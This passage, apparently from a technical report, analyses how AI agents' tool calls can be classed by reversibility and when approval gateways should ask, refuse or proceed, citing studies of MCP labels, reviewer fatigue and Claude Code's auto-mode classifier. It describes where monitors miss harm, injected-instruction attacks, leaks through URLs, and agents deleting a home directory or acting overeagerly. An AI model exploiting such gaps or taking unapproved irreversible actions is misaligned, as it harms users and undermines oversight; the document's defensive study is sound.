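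Such classes are useful when they are correct. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, the user gave new instructions that contradicted something the agent had already done. An agent that used the classes to go back only as far as the first conflict discarded an average of 0.78 finished steps per run, while one that undid everything and started again discarded 11.41. The results were about equally good.

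But Zhai and colleagues built the tools and assigned the classes themselves, so every label in the test was correct. Their examples suggest that real tools are harder to label. They list creating and deleting a file as exact inverses, but give "deleted unique data without backup" as an example of an irreversible action. Either description can fit the same `rm` command, depending on whether another copy of the file exists.

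### Five classes for calls in a declared setting

In *Can You Undo It?*, Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi classify a call partly by its circumstances. Each class describes what happens if the call succeeds as requested in a declared environment, for a particular principal (the person or agent whose permissions apply). They drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
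|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing to recover | act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | the agent can put back the exact earlier state | act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | a known further action, at a limited cost | ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | impossible | never act without authorisation | 115 |

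R3 also covers changes to access, credentials, service availability and the physical world. An unrecognised call gets R4, and a call with several effects is classed by its worst effect.

An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists where the agent can reach it, the agent already has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

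The command alone doesn't determine whether a call meets any of these requirements. An edit to a private file with a version history may meet all three. The same edit to a public web page fails the third as soon as a visitor reads it, even if the agent can restore the original text exactly. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi always class a call as R4 if it is meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message later. If a change merely triggers a notification, the class depends on the change itself. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

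### What the label comparisons measure

Waghmare and Sufi compared their registry's labels with MCP's hints for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. They translated a read-only hint into R0 and an open-world hint into R4. Of the remaining tools, they put those marked non-destructive in R1 and those marked destructive in R3. The hints and labels gave the same class for 363 tools and different classes for 118, or 24.5 per cent. The hints gave the more cautious class for 85 of those 118. For 61, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask for approval. Of these, 41 would need approval only under the hints and 20 only under the labels.

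Where the hints and the registry's labels differ, either could be wrong, because the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. The differences therefore don't show that a quarter of the hints are wrong. All 13 compensable tools in the comparison had to differ, because no combination of hints translates into R2.

Sufi then reviewed 150 tools from the registry and rated 148 of them. Sufi explained the first nine ratings individually, then approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for the other 139. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious.

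This figure doesn't measure accuracy either, because it compares one set of unverified judgements with another. The only reviewer, Sufi, is a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, and these tools are few and hard to judge. If each class were weighted by its share of the registry, agreement would be about 74 per cent.

Of the 31 tools that the registry had classed as restorable (R1), only one stayed there. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Across the whole review, differences arose partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who would carry out the recovery. Two people can differ on these assumptions even if they agree on what a tool does.

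### When a documented undo only partly works

Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery directly by calling six real tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program. They recorded the state before the call, after the call and after the undo, in 16 situations with two test files each.

The registry had put `git_commit` in R1 because a soft reset moves the branch back to where it was and leaves the files alone. After an ordinary commit, the reset restored everything that was measured. It failed to do so when the commit completed a merge, which combines two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps marker files that record the other line. The commit removes these markers, and the soft reset doesn't bring them back. The files look right, but Git no longer has a record that a merge was in progress, so the next commit would save the combined files without the link to the other line of work.

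The `git_reset` tool, which unstages changes, has a similar exception. A developer can stage one version of a file and then keep editing it. If the agent unstages the file and adds it again, Git stages the newer version. Adding the file again undoes the reset only if the two versions were the same.

Closing a browser tab that contains an unsent draft is the clearest example of one action with several outcomes. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages in three browsers, closed the tabs and tried to get the text back.

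| Draft | Open the address again, any browser | Restore the closed tab, Chromium or Firefox | Restore the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | empty | full draft | empty |
| Text box that the page saves after every change | full draft | full draft | full draft |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | empty | empty | empty |

The browser may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers controlled Safari through its ordinary desktop interface, while Chromium and Firefox ran without a visible window and restored tabs through a programming interface. The test still shows that the outcome of "close tab" depends on how the page stores text and how the agent tries to recover it. The browser tool's documentation can't cover this for every website.

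### Undoing an action after someone else's work

An undo can also restore the earlier state exactly and still lose data. For example, if an agent creates a table and someone else adds a row to it, dropping the table deletes that row. In the SQLite test of this case, a check that compared only the starting and final states would have passed.

Files have the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit after a later edit had been made.

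| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if nothing has changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | undoes the agent's edit | undoes the agent's edit | undoes the agent's edit |
| A colleague changes another paragraph | erases the colleague's work | does nothing | removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague changes the same line | erases the colleague's work | does nothing | does nothing |

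In Git, the usual command for removing the last commit removes the wrong one if a colleague has committed since the agent did. It takes the colleague's commit off the branch and leaves the agent's in place.

Sometimes a more precise undo avoids the damage. With SQLite, the researchers saved a row's old value before the agent changed it, then restored that value only if the row still contained what the agent had written. This preserved a later change to another row, and if somebody had since changed the same row, the undo left it alone. The tests ran the steps one after another, so they don't show what would happen if someone made a change while the undo was running.

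*Baseline* (2025), a design for keeping versions of data, defines the ideal result of undoing an action as what "would have happened" without that action but with all the later ones. The merge achieves this "selective undo" when the edits are in different paragraphs. But the definition gives no obvious answer for the dropped table, because nobody could have added a row to a table that never existed. Someone has to decide whether removing the agent's table is worth losing the row.

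An agent cannot learn from documentation whether a colleague will edit the file in the next hour. Documentation can at most describe how to check for later changes before running the undo.

### Commands whose text leaves the effect open

The setting can determine whether a command changes anything at all, as well as whether anyone can undo it. In SQL, the usual language for databases, a query that begins with SELECT normally fetches data. But PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* documents this query, which sets a counter used for numbering new rows:

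```
SELECT setval('myseq', 42);
```

The next row to use the counter gets the number 43. Other users see the change immediately, and it remains even if the agent rolls back the transaction that contained the query. A gateway that treated every SELECT as read-only would let the query through, and a reviewer who expected a rollback to undo the change would be wrong.

The PostgreSQL manual documents `setval`, but developers can also write their own functions, which it doesn't cover. According to PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories*, a function in the default category "can do anything, including modifying the database". A query such as `SELECT monthly_summary()` could therefore calculate a total or delete last month's records, and the reader has to look up what `monthly_summary` does in that particular database. PostgreSQL also has a category for functions that are not allowed to modify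 the database, but a function in that category can still call one that does.

Ordinary development commands raise the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent running `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program and also runs scripts from the outside packages the program uses. A malicious package's script could read the user's private keys and change their shell settings. Even accurate documentation for `cargo build` can't list the contents of every package.

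A file's name can affect what a command deletes. In one of the 290 reports of agents misusing files that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent tried to delete a file called `~`. In the shell, `~` stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead.

### Effects that remain after a cancellation

These cases mostly involve files and databases, whose state can be inspected. Outside services add further problems, many of which Trofimov and Novikov catalogue alongside their census of MCP labels. They describe eight "anomalies", in which every tool may work correctly but the combined result is wrong.

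| Cause | Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know whether a call worked | Duplicated effect | It repeats a payment that had gone through |
| | Missing effect | It completes an order although the payment had failed |
| | Orphaned compensation | It refunds a payment that never happened |
| The task changes or fails partway | Residue | A non-refundable ticket remains after the trip is off |
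| | Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before approval, which then fails |
| | Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that the agent has since released |
| Others are involved | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of a document |
| | Phantom compensation | A supplier has already acted on an offer that the agent withdraws |

To illustrate residue, Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 budget for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. Both bookings succeed but together exceed the budget, so the agent cancels them. The hotel booking disappears, but the flight is non-refundable. A single reversibility label for the booking tool can't be right for every ticket, because the fare conditions determine whether cancellation returns the money.

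Whether an offer to a supplier can be reversed depends on what the supplier does after receiving it. The agent can cancel the offer successfully, but the supplier has already seen it and may have ordered materials. The agent has no command that can reverse that decision, and may not know about it.

When a command's outcome is unknown, reversing it also requires finding out whether it took effect. A refund corrects a mistaken payment only if the payment went through, and an agent that never received a response can't tell whether it did. A reliable status query would settle the question, but the provider has to offer one.

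Some services let the agent postpone the irreversible step. A price quote would have shown that the trip was over budget before the agent bought anything, and a hold that expires automatically would have given it time to check. Trofimov and Novikov point out that neither is possible in a negotiation, because the agent can only learn how the other party will respond by making an offer.

### Saving the earlier state

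An agent can often make an action reversible by preparing for it. Every reversible tool in *CoAgent* has one part that saves whatever the undo will need, one that makes the change and one that restores the earlier state. The saved copies last only until the agent's session commits its work, so the action is harder to reverse after that.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example involving an agent that modifies its own settings. If the agent changes a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, undoing the change requires a saved record of the 30. It also requires a record of whether the setting existed before, because if it didn't, the correct undo is to delete it.

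In the experiment, a language model wrote changes of this kind for 600 tasks. In 197 cases, the change achieved its purpose but failed the recovery tests, which started from many different states. Another program, with access to information that the model didn't have, then searched for a working recovery procedure. With a basic set of operations for saving and restoring state, it found one for 48 of the 197. With a larger set that also covered files, network connections and other parts of the system, it found one for 191. Almost all of these changes were reversible if the system saved the right things. The experiment covers only the agent's own software, so it didn't test actions such as sending an email.

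Records of real losses also show that preparation matters. Zhong and colleagues examined the consequences of 207 incidents and attack demonstrations from their collection. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40 per cent involved a permanent total or partial loss, 29 per cent took considerable effort to recover from and 31 per cent were easy to recover from. Work already committed to Git was easy to restore, while uncommitted work was sometimes lost. People are probably more likely to post about a disaster than about a quickly repaired mistake, so 40 per cent may be too high for misuse in general.

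Saving everything needed to undo a command is difficult. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that records a file's contents before each edit. This record misses changes made by shell commands, such as `npm install` rewriting a project's list of package versions, so the agent also saves a snapshot of the project in a separate Git repository at every step that modifies files.

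Snapshots can't undo everything either. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that returns an agent's working folder to an earlier point, can't reverse network requests or changes in outside services. If the working folder is itself a Git repository, a rewind restores the files but not the repository's history, so the agent's commits remain. An operator who knew only that the system could "rewind" might not expect this.

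Zhong and colleagues' own system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes to files in a separate layer until the user accepts them, instead of copying everything back. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. Under this system even `rm` is reversible until the user accepts the result, but the protection covers only files.

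### Labels with conditions

Supporters of fixed labels can reply that in most of these cases the label was written with too much confidence. If a label gives the worst likely outcome by default, a pending merge or a non-refundable ticket can't make it dangerously wrong. Its author can then list the conditions that make the action milder. The label for `git_commit`, for example, needs only an exception for merges.

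Waghmare and Sufi's system already has such rules for particular arguments. An operator can also lower a tool's class for a particular setting by recording a reason, but never for a disclosure. If the reason is a saved copy, the system requires confirmation that the copy exists before the call runs, and without it the original class applies. The system passed all 738 checks of its argument rules, but the researchers derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows them.

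This reply is largely convincing, and it narrows the dispute. A condition such as "reversible if no merge is pending" belongs to the command, so an author can document it once for everyone, but someone still has to check whether a merge is pending when the command is run. *POLAR* checks some of its curator's conditions against the current state. It can do this only for conditions that the gateway can observe, which usually excludes a supplier's reaction.

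A command's classification can also depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. Fetching a web page normally only reads, but an agent that has just read private records could leak them by including them in the URL. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's system therefore treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination.

They tested this rule on recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Some came from τ²-bench, the customer-service test, and the rest from AgentDojo, which plants an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads. They compared the rule with a simpler gate that requires approval before every write.

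| Gate | Harmful actions stopped, out of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only before highly serious actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Asks before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Also considers what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The last gate stopped 11 more harmful actions with only nine more requests. All 11 depended on treating web retrieval as a possible leak, and without that assumption the total fell back to 18. The 29 cases came from 47 runs in which the attack succeeded. The other 18 runs were left out because the researchers couldn't identify the action responsible. Because the runs were recordings, they also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

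The same recordings contained few opportunities to reduce the number of requests by saving copies. Of the 59 times an agent added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for a private saved copy, and all 15 files could be restored in simulation. But only one of the 15 was in an ordinary run, so ordinary users would have seen 1,903 requests instead of 1,904. Saving copies would presumably help more with agents that spend most of their time editing files.

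### `storectl` with perfect documentation

With complete documentation, an agent could work out the classes below, assuming that the volume is private.

| Circumstances | `release` | `release --reclaim` |
|---|---|---|
| Idle host, and the agent may run `attach` | R1 | R4 |
| Writes waiting in the cache | R4, because those writes are lost | R4 |
| Idle host, but only an administrator may run `attach` | R3 | R4 |
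| Idle host, with a tested copy of the contents elsewhere | R1, if the agent may run `attach` | probably R2 |

The documentation is enough to fill in most of the second column, because `--reclaim` is irreversible unless somebody has made a copy. Even with a copy, R2 seems more accurate than R1, because the agent would have to create a new volume and the old snapshots would be missing. A fixed label of R4, with an exception for a tested copy, would work well for nearly every user.

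No single class is right for plain `release`. R1 is wrong on the busy database server, and R4 requires agents to ask before disconnecting an idle test volume. A conditional label is better, and it also shows the agent that it can make the command safer by stopping the database and waiting for the cache to empty before releasing the volume.

Even after that, another host may take the volume before `attach` runs. Taking it back would interrupt that host's programs, so just before the undo, the agent has to check again whether another host is using the volume.

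## How to act when the answer is uncertain

An agent may read the help text, try a preview and inspect the machine, and still not know whether a command will destroy something that matters. It can then run the command, ask a person, refuse, or investigate further. Running the command risks a loss, and the other choices take someone's time or leave work undone.

### When a question is worth asking

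Let *p* be the chance that an action does irreversible harm, *L* the loss if it does, *c* the loss from asking a person, and *h* the chance that the person stops a harmful action.

```
expected cost of going ahead = p × L
expected cost of asking      = c + p × (1 − h) × L

ask when  p × h × L > c
```

Each time a gateway asks a person, it imposes a burden *c*, and some harmful actions still get through because the person misses them. Asking is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents is larger than *c*.

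Suppose a mistake would cost $20,000 and asking a question costs $1. The $1 figure is a guess, but a reasonable one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated agent. Those who had to decide on all 18 of its actions took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per question. At $90 an hour, eight seconds costs 20 cents, which leaves 80 cents for the interruption to other work.

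If the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions, the gateway should ask whenever *p* is above 1 in 10,000. If the reviewer catches only one in twenty, the gateway should ask less often, only when *p* is above 1 in 1,000, because each question still costs a dollar but prevents very little harm.

Refusing a harmless action also costs the user whatever the action would have achieved. If that is worth $50, the cheapest choice depends on *p* as follows.

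| Chance of catching harm (*h*) | Go ahead | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1 in 10,000 | in between | above about 1 in 205 |
| 0.05 | below 1 in 1,000 | in between | above about 1 in 390 |

As *h* falls, the range in which asking is best shrinks from both ends. When *h* is below about 2 per cent, the range disappears, and the gateway would do better to decide by itself whether to go ahead or refuse.

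The rule assumes that the person approves every harmless action and answers at once. It also needs a value for *p*, which manual pages don't give. If the documentation doesn't describe the risk, a pessimistic guess is safer than assuming zero. Averages are a poor guide to a loss that would close the company, so an operator facing one should set *L* well above the cost of repairs or forbid the action.

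### Why frequent prompts catch less

Estimates of *h* vary widely. When Yan's participants had to decide on every action, they blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond the task. For example, 22 of 34 people refused to allow the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. But each person saw only 18 actions, described in plain language, and seven of them went beyond the task. A developer who meets one bad command among hundreds of good ones has much less reason to be watchful.

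Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment closer to that situation. The company had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so *h* may be higher in ordinary use. Lower stakes don't explain the decline within a session as easily, although people who reach a fiftieth prompt may differ from those who finish sooner.

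This decline is a cost of asking that *c* doesn't include. If *h* falls in a straight line from 17 to 5 per cent over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by about a quarter of a percentage point. In a session with a 1 in 100 chance of a $20,000 mistake later on, one unnecessary prompt therefore adds about 50 cents to the expected loss.

User review fails partly because users get tired of prompts, and partly because the prompts can tell them too little. Zhong and colleagues found that user review played a part in 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge by. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run.

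Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. However, developers who inspected diffs, which list code changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely. The survey can't show that inspecting diffs caused the extra care, but diffs do give a reviewer something specific to check.

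*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates reviewer fatigue. The reviewer is perfect for a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 reviews and 125 deliberately difficult actions, the safest gateway sent 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 per cent for a gateway that sent everything. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the result shows only that asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively if people tire in roughly this way.

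### Who asks by default

Many applications run tools without asking the user for approval. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source programs that connect language models to MCP tools, 25 of them applications and 16 kits for building agents. By default, 32 had no approval step, including all the kits and 16 of the applications. Of the other nine, seven prompted the user before ordinary tool calls, one used the tool's annotations to decide whether to prompt, and one used a language model as a classifier.

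A server can also request confirmation by sending the application a question to show the user. Few servers do this, and it often fails because many applications don't pass the question on. Some servers then run the tool anyway. Others accept a "confirm" setting that the model can fill in by itself. The developers of one mapping server left its confirmation off by default because they expected applications to request it.

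Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7 per cent of the pairs, weighted to reflect the registry, the tool would run without any enforced approval. Adding seven closed-source applications lowers this to 47.5 per cent, so the figure depends heavily on which applications are included.

| Default | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools refused | Prompts for flagged tools that aren't destructive |
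|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every application prompts unless the label is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses if its server can't ask | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

"Safe" here means the tool's author has marked it as read-only or non-destructive. Prompting before running any other tool follows MCP's cautious defaults and closes most of the gap. The remaining 5.4 per cent are destructive tools wrongly marked as read-only or non-destructive.

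The last column covers tools that the researchers' program had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be. The user would have to answer a prompt for 82.6 per cent of these pairs of tools and applications instead of 32.5 per cent. All these figures count pairs, not calls, so they don't show how many prompts a user would get in a working day. They also show only whether an approval step exists, not whether anyone reads the prompt. If the extra prompts bring *h* down towards 5 per cent, much of the protection shown in the third row would be lost in practice.

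### Claude Code's automatic classifier

Anthropic released a classifier called auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 to reduce the burden of permission prompts. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intention was unclear.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions are checked before they run. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, on the grounds that version control makes them reviewable, although it can't restore uncommitted work. Shell commands, web requests and outside tools go to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to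 make a bad decision, or tool output, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged and allows most of them.

| | False alarms, among 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses, among 52 overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
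| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reconsiders only actions that the first would have blocked, so it reduces false alarms but also lets through some actions that should be blocked. A false alarm usually does little harm, since the agent is told the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

The 17 per cent comes from about nine misses among 52 actions. The sample is small because it includes only cases where Claude attempted something dangerous in a real session and someone noticed and recorded it. By the usual calculation, the true rate for actions like these could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect.

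In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on a shared server. A better manual wouldn't correct this mistake, because the classifier had already identified what the command would do.

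Auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). To justify the change, Anthropic ran the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown the testers. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), while the testers blocked 143. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had blocked.

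The comparison comes from the company that sells the product, and "clearly dangerous" commands are easier to recognise than the overeager actions in the earlier test. But the gap is far too large for either point to reverse it. A less controlled comparison of real sessions also favoured auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

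By the same formula, an automatic check that costs a cent and catches 83 per cent of harmful actions is worth running whenever *p* is above about 1 in 1.7 million, ignoring false alarms. A gateway can therefore check almost everything automatically and ask people about only a few cases.

Error rates are much higher when the task is ambiguous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Code's permission checker on tasks that deliberately left out limits, such as whose files an agent might delete. The checker approved 13 of 24 actions outside the intended limits and blocked 19 of 52 within them. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and had the checker judge the same actions again, wrongful approvals fell from 67 to 8 per cent and wrongful blocks from 42 to 2 per cent.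 The 67 per cent figure differs from 13 in 24 because the checker doesn't always give the same answer twice.

Most of the errors in that test occurred because the checker lacked information that a more powerful model couldn't have supplied. An operator can write this information down once as limits, for example "delete only volumes whose names begin with `test-`", and a gateway can then decide many cases it would otherwise have to ask about.

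### How rare irreversible actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available estimate of how often agents' actions are irreversible. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, made in late 2025 and early 2026, and judged that 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

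The researchers couldn't inspect the calls by hand for privacy reasons, and some of the calls were probably tests rather than real work. Nearly half came from software engineering, where long runs of small file edits lower the share. An agent that handles customers' orders presumably has a much higher share.

Combining this share with the classifier's error rates gives a rough picture of 10,000 actions.

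```
irreversible:  10,000 × 0.8%  = 80       missed:        80 × 17%     ≈ 14
other:         10,000 − 80    = 9,920    false alarms:  9,920 × 0.4% ≈ 40
```

In this calculation, only 80 actions in 10,000 are irreversible, so even a 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than misses. The result isn't a forecast, because the rates come from different populations: the 0.8 per cent from many companies' agents, the 0.4 per cent from Anthropic's own staff, and the 17 per cent from 52 selected actions. With the error rates from the ambiguous tasks, the same calculation gives about 43 misses and 3,600 false alarms.

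The classifier is also meant to detect something other than irreversibility. Most irreversible actions are exactly what the user wanted, so a classifier is right to allow a requested email to a customer. Suppose that 80 of 10,000 actions are irreversible, and that one in a hundred of those 80 is a mistake costing $20,000. That is 0.8 mistakes on average, an expected loss of $16,000. A reviewer with an *h* of 0.5 who answers a question about every action prevents $8,000 of this loss, but the questions cost $10,000. If the gateway asks only about the 80 irreversible actions, the reviewer prevents the same $8,000 for $80 and is probably more alert.

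Judging reversibility from documentation is useful mainly because it can avoid thousands of pointless questions. Even an imperfect reading can do this, provided that it rarely classifies an irreversible action as harmless.

### Refusing or allowing only reads

Refusing every command that the gateway can't classify is simple and needs no human attention, so it suits an agent that runs overnight. It works best if the refusal includes a reason, because the agent may then find a safer command. But it blocks much useful work. In the retail tests, for example, *POLAR* lost reward because it refused returns that customers had asked for.

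A milder policy is to allow only the read-only forms of a command. The agent can then keep investigating, and what it finds may settle the question. But it can't finish a task that requires a change, and the policy depends on identifying the read-only forms correctly. Reading can also expose secrets, as it did when the PocketOS agent found a token.

Both policies are more useful as a first step than as a final decision. A gateway can block the unfamiliar change, still allow reads, and let the agent try again with better evidence.

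### Gathering more evidence

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models when an agent should stop looking for information and ask a person. Several agents can ask the same person, and each lacks a piece of information that may be in existing records. The model assigns separate penalties to searching, interrupting the person, getting an answer and leaving a task unfinished.

Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if they do, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 17 per cent, and after two it falls to 10 per cent. At some point asking becomes a better use of effort than another search. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking earlier, since it can carry on while it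 waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

The model is about missing instructions rather than dangerous commands. It also assumes that whatever a search finds is correct, which an agent reading a manual can't assume.

Observing a command's effects avoids relying on unclear documentation. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which saves the state of an isolated container with no network access before running each of an agent's shell commands in it. Caper then gives a language model a short report of what changed. It keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

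The main test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, so only the code behind the command differed.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
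| The same, plus effects observed by Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an approval step, 71.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Predicting the effects made the approver safer but no more selective, since it still blocked most harmless commands. Observing the effects removed nearly all of these false alarms. In one case, a database migration also dropped three tables, and the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

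The researchers designed this test so that the text of the command couldn't reveal the difference, a design that favours Caper. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks by other researchers, the advantage was smaller: 6.7 per cent ended in harm with Caper and 14.8 per cent with the best of six existing systems. The median approval took about three seconds with or without the report, and the container added half a second to each command it allowed.

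Better evidence doesn't always mean many more interruptions. In the replay, considering what the agent had already read added only nine approval requests. Caper can't restore anything outside its container, so when a command sends an email or calls a hosting provider's API, the agent still has to rely on a test account, the documentation or a person.

### Deciding about `storectl`

Suppose an administrator asks an agent to free some space, and the agent considers running `release --reclaim` on a volume that looks unused. The agent has worked out from the help text that the command probably destroys the volume's contents. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 50 chance that somebody still needs the contents, in which case losing them would cost $20,000, and that freeing the space is worth $50. Copying the volume elsewhere first costs $10, and restoring it from the copy would cost $300.

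| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.02 × $20,000 = $400 |
| Ask someone with an *h* of 0.05 | $1 + 0.02 × 0.95 × $20,000 = $381 |
| Ask someone with an *h* of 0.5 | $1 + 0.02 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $201 |
| Refuse | 0.98 × $50 = $49 |
| Copy the volume, check the copy, then go ahead | $10 + 0.02 × $300 = $16 |

The figures are invented, and the space might not be worth the trouble of copying a very large volume, but the ranking is still useful. Asking is much better than going ahead only if the person is likely to catch the mistake, and even then, preparing a way to undo the command is better than asking.

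The wording of the question also affects *h*. An administrator asked to approve `storectl volume release NAME --reclaim` can consult only the same mild help text as the agent. But an administrator who doesn't know `storectl` can still answer "This will probably erase the volume and may erase its snapshots. Does anyone still need them?" If this wording raised *h* to 0.9, the expected cost of asking would fall to $41, less than the cost of refusing.

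The previews need less caution. Even if one in a thousand made real changes, the chance of destroying data that somebody needs would be 1 in 50,000, which is below the threshold for asking an attentive reviewer.

Losing a few seconds of transactions by running plain `release` might cost $500, so with an *h* of 0.5, asking is worthwhile if the chance of loss is above 1 in 250. The useful evidence is on the machine. If the agent finds that no program is using the volume and no writes are waiting, it can go ahead without asking. On the busy database server, it has to stop the database first, and if it doesn't have permission, it can ask the administrator for that specifically.
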